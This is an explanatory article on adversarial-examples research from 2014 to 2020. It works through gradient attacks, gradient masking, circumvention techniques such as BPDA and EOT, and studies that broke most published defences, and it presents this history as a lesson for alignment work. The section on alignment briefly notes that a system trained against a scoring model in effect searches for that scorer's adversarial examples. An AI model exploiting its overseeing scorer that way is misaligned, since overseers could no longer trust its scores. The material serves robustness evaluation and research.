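# Adversarial examples research, 2014 to 2020, as a precedent for crowded empirical subfields in AI alignment

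## What adversarial examples are and why alignment researchers cite them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. Researchers reported the effect in deep neural networks at the end of 2013, and over the next seven years it became one of the busiest topics in machine learning. Many papers proposed defences, but other researchers broke most of those they re-tested, and accuracy under attack on a common test rose slowly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, now cite that record as a warning about their own work.

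### Classifiers and where the attacks came from

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, the field's main test bed, consists of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses its weights, which are adjustable numbers, to turn these into one score per class, and returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. It does this using the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels instead, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

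The idea predates the deep-learning literature. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces it to work from 2004 onwards by Dalvi and others, who showed that a spammer could get past a simple spam filter with a limited number of well-chosen edits to an email. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) also begins its history of the field with the security of systems other than deep networks.

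Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based evasion attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose open copy dates from 2017. They modified a malicious PDF file by following the gradient of the detector's score towards "legitimate", up to a maximum distance from the original. Earlier evasion methods had worked only on linear and closely related classifiers, but this one worked on any classifier with a usable gradient, including neural networks. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the detector and instead trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that.

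Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which they revised in 2014. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph in one set "ostrich". Their results on handwritten digits suggest that this is not simply fragility to noise. Crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06, on a scale where black to white is 1, reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable but 51% of them still correctly classified. The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

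### The one-step attack, and why tiny changes add up

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any one value. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people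 can still read the digits.

Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear model, in which the score is just each pixel value times its weight, summed. Nudge each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign and every nudge pushes the score the same way. The total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01:

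3,072 × (8/255) × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

A single pixel value contributes about 0.0003 to the total shift of 0.96. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities with a logistic curve, a shift of that size can lower the probability of the correct class from 62% to 38%, which flips the answer. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same average size, it would be about 47.

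The shift is large mainly because the sign of each nudge is chosen according to its weight. If each value moved by 8/255 up or down at random, most of the nudges would cancel, and with equal-sized weights the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is consistent with the weak effect of random noise on the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output is linear within patches of the input space. It found that an image and its attacked version lie in different patches, and that the output bends more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. This contradicts the argument's assumption about deep networks. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, and the one-step attack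 works on deep networks whatever the right explanation is.

### What the attacker may know and change

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may know and change, because an attacker who can change the whole image can always succeed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal in the threat model (any error, or one particular wrong label). They point out that without a threat model, most claims about a defence are either impossible to refute or trivially false.

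The usual limit on change is the 8/255 of the example above. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most eight steps. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) was able to take 98 CIFAR-10 models from it, published between 2018 and 2024, but only 30 models for ImageNet, a larger image collection with a limit of 4/255. The limit is a convention that keeps the true label the same and makes results comparable. Real attackers have no reason to respect it, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

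The standard assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence. This follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Knowing the defence lets the attacker design an adaptive attack, which targets that particular defence after it is fixed. An off-the-shelf attack may fail against a new defence for uninteresting reasons such as gradient masking, where the defence disrupts the gradients that attacks follow but leaves the model's errors in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

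A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network to 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters them within the budget, and for ordinary networks it can drop to the level of random guessing.

Strictly, the second number, robust accuracy, should count only the images for which no allowed change produces an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run particular attacks and report the share of images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy, the true figure is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Certified defences give a lower bound,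 often far below the true value, by proving that no change within a stated size alters the prediction.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, and the one-step attack made the examples quick to generate. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack in training to cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%. However, the 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples.

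Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general problem as one formula:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes within 8/255 per value. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ that raises the loss most on this image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights θ that keep the loss low despite that change. The one-step attack is a crude attempt at the inner maximization. Mądry and colleagues instead started from random points near the original image and took many small steps, correcting the image after each one to keep the total change within S.

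If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no allowed change fools the model on those images. This guarantee depends on finding the worst allowed change to each image, and gradient steps only approximate it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found very similar peaks in the loss each time, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. They took this and the digit results (over 89%) to suggest that secure networks were "within reach".

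### Why this history matters to alignment

Alignment researchers cite adversarial examples partly because random testing rarely finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching that failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it at once. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this to alignment plans that use one model to score or inspect another. If a system is trained to get a high score from a helper model, its training is in effect a search for the helper's adversarial examples. FAR.AI admits that work on small image changes is an imperfect guide, since an alignment scheme might tolerate many errors as long as none is catastrophic. It also calls robustness "a relatively crowded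 area" with modest progress, and advises people to be selective about projects there.

That advice raises the question of whether a researcher with a year to spend is likely to add knowledge by writing another paper on an empirical alignment topic where dozens of groups already publish. In a crowded subfield, one with so many papers that another may add little, they may well not, but the number of publications alone doesn't settle the question. Adversarial examples research is an unusually good precedent to study because the task stayed fixed for years, performance was scored with a single number, and outsiders later checked the results.

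People who cite the history of adversarial examples research tend not to separate the number of papers from the amount of progress. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers that the field had produced "over nine thousand papers in ten years" but "very limited progress". The large number of papers is easy to establish, since Croce and colleagues had already cited more than 3,000. But such totals include papers on attacks as well as defences, and they measure how much attention the topic received.

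The claim that most defences failed is about error rates, and it rests on the defences that researchers chose to re-test. "Failed" here means only that re-testing refuted the published robustness claims. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they examined but expressly declined to say that the underlying techniques have no merit.

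Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort produces less than the one before. Showing this requires a series of results on one fixed test, compared with some measure of the effort that went into them. A high failure rate is not enough, because nine defences in ten could fail every year while the tenth raises the best robust accuracy by the same few points. Slow progress is not enough either, because a slow pace can be steady. Gains could also shrink even if every paper were correct.

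This difference affects how a researcher might best use a year. If the main problem is that published defences do not hold up, re-testing them is probably very valuable, however crowded the area looks. If returns have diminished, even careful work of the same kind will add little, and the researcher would do better to work on something else.

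## How a defence can pass its own test and still fail

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with a repeated gradient attack, and many of the defences that later failed had passed such a test in the papers that proposed them. A defence passed if the attack found few adversarial examples, either because few existed or because the attack missed them. The reported robust accuracy looks the same in both cases.

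### Projected gradient descent

The usual repeated attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step method that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. It applies one update over and over:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, usually well below the budget ε. The clip operation moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value.

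Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the slope for this pixel stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because the clip undoes every further step. If changes elsewhere in the image then turn the slope negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. The one-step attack cannot make such corrections because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

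A careful evaluator starts from a random point within the budget, runs the attack until the loss stops rising, and repeats this from other starting points. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and restarts kept reaching similar peaks. They therefore conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and called it a "universal" attack of this kind. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative. A defence that makes gradients uninformative weakens all attacks that rely on them, including PGD.

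### A defence that only rounds

Suppose a model takes a single number between 0 and 1. A preprocessor rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier returns class A if the rounded value is below 0.5 and class B otherwise. The input is 0.43, which rounds to 0.4 and belongs to class A. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker may choose any value from 0.37 to 0.49. The loss rises with the rounded value.

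PGD needs the slope of the loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule this is the slope of the loss at the rounded value, times the slope of the rounding function. Rounding is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, so:

dL/dx = (slope of the loss at 0.4) × 0 = 0

Every update then has size zero. After a thousand steps the input is still 0.43, and the evaluator records a success for the defence. But an input of 0.49 is within the budget and rounds to 0.5, which is class B.

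A re-tester can get past this by keeping the rounding when computing the model's output but treating the rounding's slope as 1 when computing the gradient, as if rounding left the input unchanged. This approximation is reasonable because rounding never moves the input by more than 0.05. The gradient is now positive, and two steps of 0.03 take the input to 0.46 and then 0.49, which flips the class. Athalye and colleagues call the general technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the defence unchanged and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient.

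The attacker has to keep the rounding in the forward pass. An attacker who removed it altogether would be testing a model that flips at 0.5, which is out of reach from 0.43, and would wrongly conclude that the input is safe. Athalye and colleagues saw something similar on real defences, where using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective or did not work at all.

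With just one input value, random starting points would also have exposed the problem, since a third of the allowed range lies above 0.45. Random starts are less reliable for images, which have many input values. If the class flipped only when 20 separate values all rounded up, and each had the same one-in-three chance, a random start would succeed about once in 3.5 billion tries.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

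Rounding is an example of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design rather than from training. They classify these cases by what goes wrong with the gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because some part of the defence is a step function like rounding. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on such inputs. The paper that introduced the defence therefore used its own attack on the encoded values, and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% for the plain version and 30% for the adversarially trained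 one. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the adversarially trained model less robust, because it was trained against the original, weaker attack.

The identity trick from the rounding example works unchanged for many preprocessors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with JPEG compression, which discards detail by rounding but returns an image close to the original.

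Some defences deliberately make the gradient useless for finding attacks. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the k largest outputs of each layer to zero, so a tiny change in the input switches on a different set of units and makes the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues found that the gradient was valid only in a tiny region around each image, so they estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

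Shattering can also be an accident of computer arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested another defence that gave the top class a score near 0 and the other classes scores near −200. Converted to probabilities, a gap of 200 gives the other classes about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient of the standard loss would be exactly zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network's internal features instead, and accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a similar accident in networks trained on voting data, whose outputs were so close to certain that the gradient rounded to zero. A modified loss function restored the gradient.

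Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time. One defence from 2018 resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The authors attacked a small, fixed set of draws, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

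∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

where t is the random transformation and the tᵢ are n draws of it. Accuracy fell to 0.0%. A small calculation gives a feel for why averaging helps so much. If the true slope for a pixel is 1 and the noise in a single draw has a standard deviation of 5, one draw has the right sign 58% of the time (assuming normally distributed noise). The average of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time.

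Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies. The gradient through a long chain of steps is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 to about 8 × 10⁷. PixelDefend, also from 2018, used a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to move each input towards a more probable one nearby. The paper dismissed an attack through the whole defence because of the gradient problem and the computation it would need, and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the long chain and reduced accuracy to 9%.

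The re-testers also proposed a more elegant remedy, reparameterisation, which searches only among images that the purifier does not change. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the purifier g satisfies g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then g drops out of the calculation, and the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z. The re-testers tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a close match from a generator network. The generator's images included adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect purifier, but the real purifier did not reliably preserve them. The re-testers used BPDA instead and succeeded on only 45% of the digits.

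Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, and the same difficulty remains. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, cites a finding by Kassis and others that gradients computed through these purifiers were incorrect. It adds that no single procedure yet handles masking in all settings.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results, given below, that should make an evaluator distrust the gradient. In each, an attack with an advantage does no better than one without it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's weights and can only submit inputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the result carries over.

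1. One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated ones. A repeated attack should be strictly stronger, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck at a poor local peak.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, and no classifier can withstand that.
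4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 or so random points should not beat a guided search.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

If PGD starts from 0.43, the rounding model shows all of these except the first, because one-step and iterative attacks both fail there. PGD doesn't move from its starting point, however large the budget, yet a few random guesses or a single query at 0.49 would change the predicted class.

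Researchers have published such signs in their own results without acting on them. For thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A defence based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The paper presented the same accuracy curve, which falls steeply before that point, as crucial evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials. After they removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

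A defence can show none of the five signs and still fail. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as a pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network at a strength learned in training, shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a network with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training in both cases. Under PGD at a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, about six points below the network without it. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist,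 but concede that even this may miss some cases.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A defence has to withstand even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and Mucsányi and colleagues stress that breaking the gradient does not guarantee this. Athalye and colleagues point out that slowing the search does not help either, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

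How much a failed attack should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed against a weak defence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all new defences are truly robust and that the authors' attack would expose 30% of the rest. If the attack fails, the probability that the defence is robust rises from 50% to only 59%:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59

If the attack would have exposed 95% of the weak defences, the same failure would raise the probability to about 95%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new defence, and it is low for off-the-shelf attacks against any defence that disturbs the gradient. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that a researcher may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients, because the right attack may not have been found yet.

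*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One collapsed under adaptive attacks in a way typical of gradient masking. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. Against one of these, PGD with the true gradient was the most effective attack or close to it, as one would expect if the gradient were usable. This makes the result better evidence of robustness than an accuracy figure alone, though there were again hints of masking at a large perturbation budget of 16/255.

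Tramèr and colleagues relied on similar clues when one of their own attacks failed to reduce a defence's accuracy to 0%. The defence was simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking, and doubling the attack's steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They thought a much better attack was unlikely, but acknowledged that without a certificate of robustness, the question could only be tested empirically.

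### Where authors' own adaptive attacks fell short

The natural response was to ask authors to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and most did. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then broke thirteen defences, many of which had been tested with adaptive attacks.

Evaluations often reused an attack designed for an older defence. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its evaluation used BPDA, which suited the reconstruction step, and restarted the attack several times, but each step used the gradient from a single random draw. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack, they found 35% accuracy, consistent with the published result. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws at each step reduced accuracy to 15%. The evaluation of Mixup Inference,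 another randomised defence, averaged finished adversarial images from attacks that had each failed separately. Averaging within each step instead reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

Other evaluations maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and returned the class with the highest detector score. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. Adding 4 to every score raises the loss from 2 to 6, but the correct class still wins by 9 to 6. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise this loss without changing a prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over the highest-scoring other class. In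 this example that lead stays at −3, so adding 4 to every score does not increase their loss. They had first expected the defence to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", but their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Some tests were too weak, with no masking involved. One defence trains several networks to disagree with one another. Its paper reported 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%. Another paper's PGD code omitted the sign function. The gradient for a confidently classified image can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so without the sign each step hardly moves the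 image.

None of these re-tests needed a new technique, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than those tried in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues therefore call the problem methodological rather than technical. They also found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For each re-test, someone has to read the paper and the code, guess where the defence is weak, and test that guess.

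The same mistake also appears outside image classification. Model inversion attacks, which also use gradients, compromise privacy by reconstructing images that resemble a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers developed defences that change these gradients but kept testing them with fixed attacks at fixed settings, so some of the privacy they reported may reflect only the failure of the test.

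## Re-evaluation studies: how many published defences survived

Most of the evidence that published defences failed comes from three studies between 2017 and 2020. Together they re-tested 32 defences and refuted the robustness claims of 30. How far this result applies to other published defences depends on how the studies chose the 32 and defined failure, and they differ on both.

### Ten detectors, 2017

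By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from the first seven papers released on the subject. Choosing papers by release order left them little room to pick easy targets. Some schemes used a second neural network trained to recognise attacked images. Others checked for statistical oddities in the image or in the classifier's internal values, or blurred the image and checked whether the prediction changed.

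Carlini and Wagner tested these ten schemes against three attackers. One did not know that a detector was in place, one knew everything about it, and one knew its type but not its weights, so it had to develop its attack on a substitute. Six schemes did much worse than their authors had believed even against the attacker unaware of the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five schemes gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

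One of these schemes retrained the classifier with an extra class reserved for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time. They only had to change the images slightly more, with an average distance of 2.26 from the original instead of 2.05.

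Another scheme left the classifier alone and placed a separate detector beside it, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with eleven classes, the ten digits plus "adversarial". They set the eleventh score to

(detector score + 1) × (highest digit score)

where a positive detector score means that the detector suspects an attack. Suppose the highest digit score is 8. If the detector score is 0.5, the eleventh class scores 12 and wins, so the image is rejected. If the detector score is −0.5, the eleventh class scores only 4 and the image passes as a digit. Any standard attack that makes the merged classifier return a chosen digit therefore evades the detector too. It worked on every image, with an average distance of 2.31.

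Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attacker must change an image, whereas the later studies measured accuracy under a fixed limit on that change, so their results cannot be averaged together. Carlini and Wagner also found that the defences looked stronger on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10, where the same two schemes increased the necessary change by less than 5% and none of the ten made the attacked images look different from the originals.

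### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues used the cleanest sampling rule of the three studies. They took every defence accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This rule gave them nine papers and excluded two certified defences and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defence under the threat model stated in its paper, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's claim.

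| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the re-test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% | broken |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% | broken |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% | broken |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% | broken |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% | broken |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% | broken |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% | partly broken |
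| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47% | claim held |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% | claim held |

The perturbation budget was about 8/255 for every CIFAR-10 row except the last, where it was about half that. The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the table gives their accuracy without added adversarial training.

Some of the original tests were very weak. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested its method, which randomly switches off units inside the network, against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, and also had to repair a division by numbers close to zero. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input sits among its neighbours, is a less clear case. Ma and colleagues,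 who proposed using it to detect adversarial examples, told the re-testers that they had not meant it as a defence, although their paper argued that attackers would find it hard to evade. The method missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

Both defences whose claims held were forms of adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues' model kept over 70% accuracy at the smaller budget, while the cascade version kept 15%. The cascade version's claim held because its developers had run a strong attack on it and claimed only 16%. A nearly useless defence can survive a re-test if its accuracy was reported honestly, so the number of survivors is a poor measure of how much robustness the field had achieved.

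Combining the broken defences with adversarial training did not make them effective either. PixelDefend did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained network, and thermometer encoding reduced it.

Seven of the nine defences failed, or 78%. Athalye and colleagues tested every paper of this kind at the conference, so they did not pick out the weakest, but the rate depends on which kinds of paper they counted. If the three excluded papers were all sound, seven of twelve ICLR defences failed, or 58%.

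### Thirteen defences, 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences by judgement from those that had passed peer review at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Where two defences shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They circumvented all thirteen, and they state that they did not drop any selected defence after seeing the results.

The accuracy that remained varied a lot, as three of the cases show:

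| Defence | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EMPIR | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version with a base classifier | 30% | 11% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three outputs and ran ordinary PGD on the average. This reduced accuracy more than the original evaluation had, with less than a third of its budget. They note that their loss function broke one of their own rules, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks. The second row covers the defence they had expected to hold, in a version that adds a separate detector for each class to a standard classifier.

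Although ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under attack, the same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues did find some value in ME-Net's masked images. A network trained on them kept about 10% accuracy under attack even after the preprocessing was removed, which is unusual without adversarial training.

"Circumvented" therefore covers everything from a complete collapse in accuracy to a loss of some percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues were testing whether each paper had evaluated its defence adequately, so they counted any substantial drop below the claimed accuracy. They also report that most of the thirteen defences did not increase robustness at all, since accuracy fell to the level of an undefended or otherwise comparable model.

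Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the teams behind all thirteen defences. One team never replied, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked. Other researchers had independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen, a detector that compares a network's outputs with and without added noise. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0%.

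### Better testing, similar results

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that adaptive testing went from almost unknown in 2017 to nearly universal in 2020. Access to code improved as well. In 2018, complete source code had been released for four of the nine ICLR defences, and in 2020 the re-testers could get the code for all thirteen. Yet the re-testers defeated all ten defences in 2017, seven of nine in 2018 and all thirteen in 2020.

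These figures don't show that better testing achieved nothing. The two studies chose their defences differently: Athalye and colleagues had to include adversarial training because the conference had accepted it, while Tramèr and colleagues were free to look for new ideas. By the second study, attackers also had three more years of practice. "Nearly all" is an overstatement, since Tramèr and colleagues report that three of the thirteen papers, including EMPIR, contained no explicit test against adaptive attacks.

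The figures do support the narrower conclusion that, even when a new defence had passed its authors' own adaptive test, readers in 2020 had good reason to wait for someone else to try to break it.

### One character, and three breaks before it

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini tested a recent defence from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The defended model had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he tested, although an attack should lower it. He then changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

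Carlini does not name the defence in the talk, but the details match Sabre, the subject of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). Sabre filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The Sabre paper claimed that this cut the success rate of the best CIFAR-10 attacks from 29% to 11%.

The one-character change was the last of four breaks. Sabre's original evaluation used BPDA, which in this case treated the slope of the preprocessing step as 1. Sabre already had a usable gradient, so the approximation replaced it with a worse one. Carlini removed the approximation by editing one line, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

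The authors acknowledged this and released new code that also rounded the pixel values, which their paper had not described. Their rounding function was meant to have a usable slope, but the slope was negative almost everywhere, so an attack that followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini added BPDA, this time because it was needed, and again reached 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though on a model he had trained himself. The next release included the authors' own trained model and rounded the input to eight levels. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and again measured 0%.

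A fourth version, in June 2024, had no rounding. The standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%. When Carlini put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He offered two possible reasons why the gradient pointed backwards but did not establish which was right.

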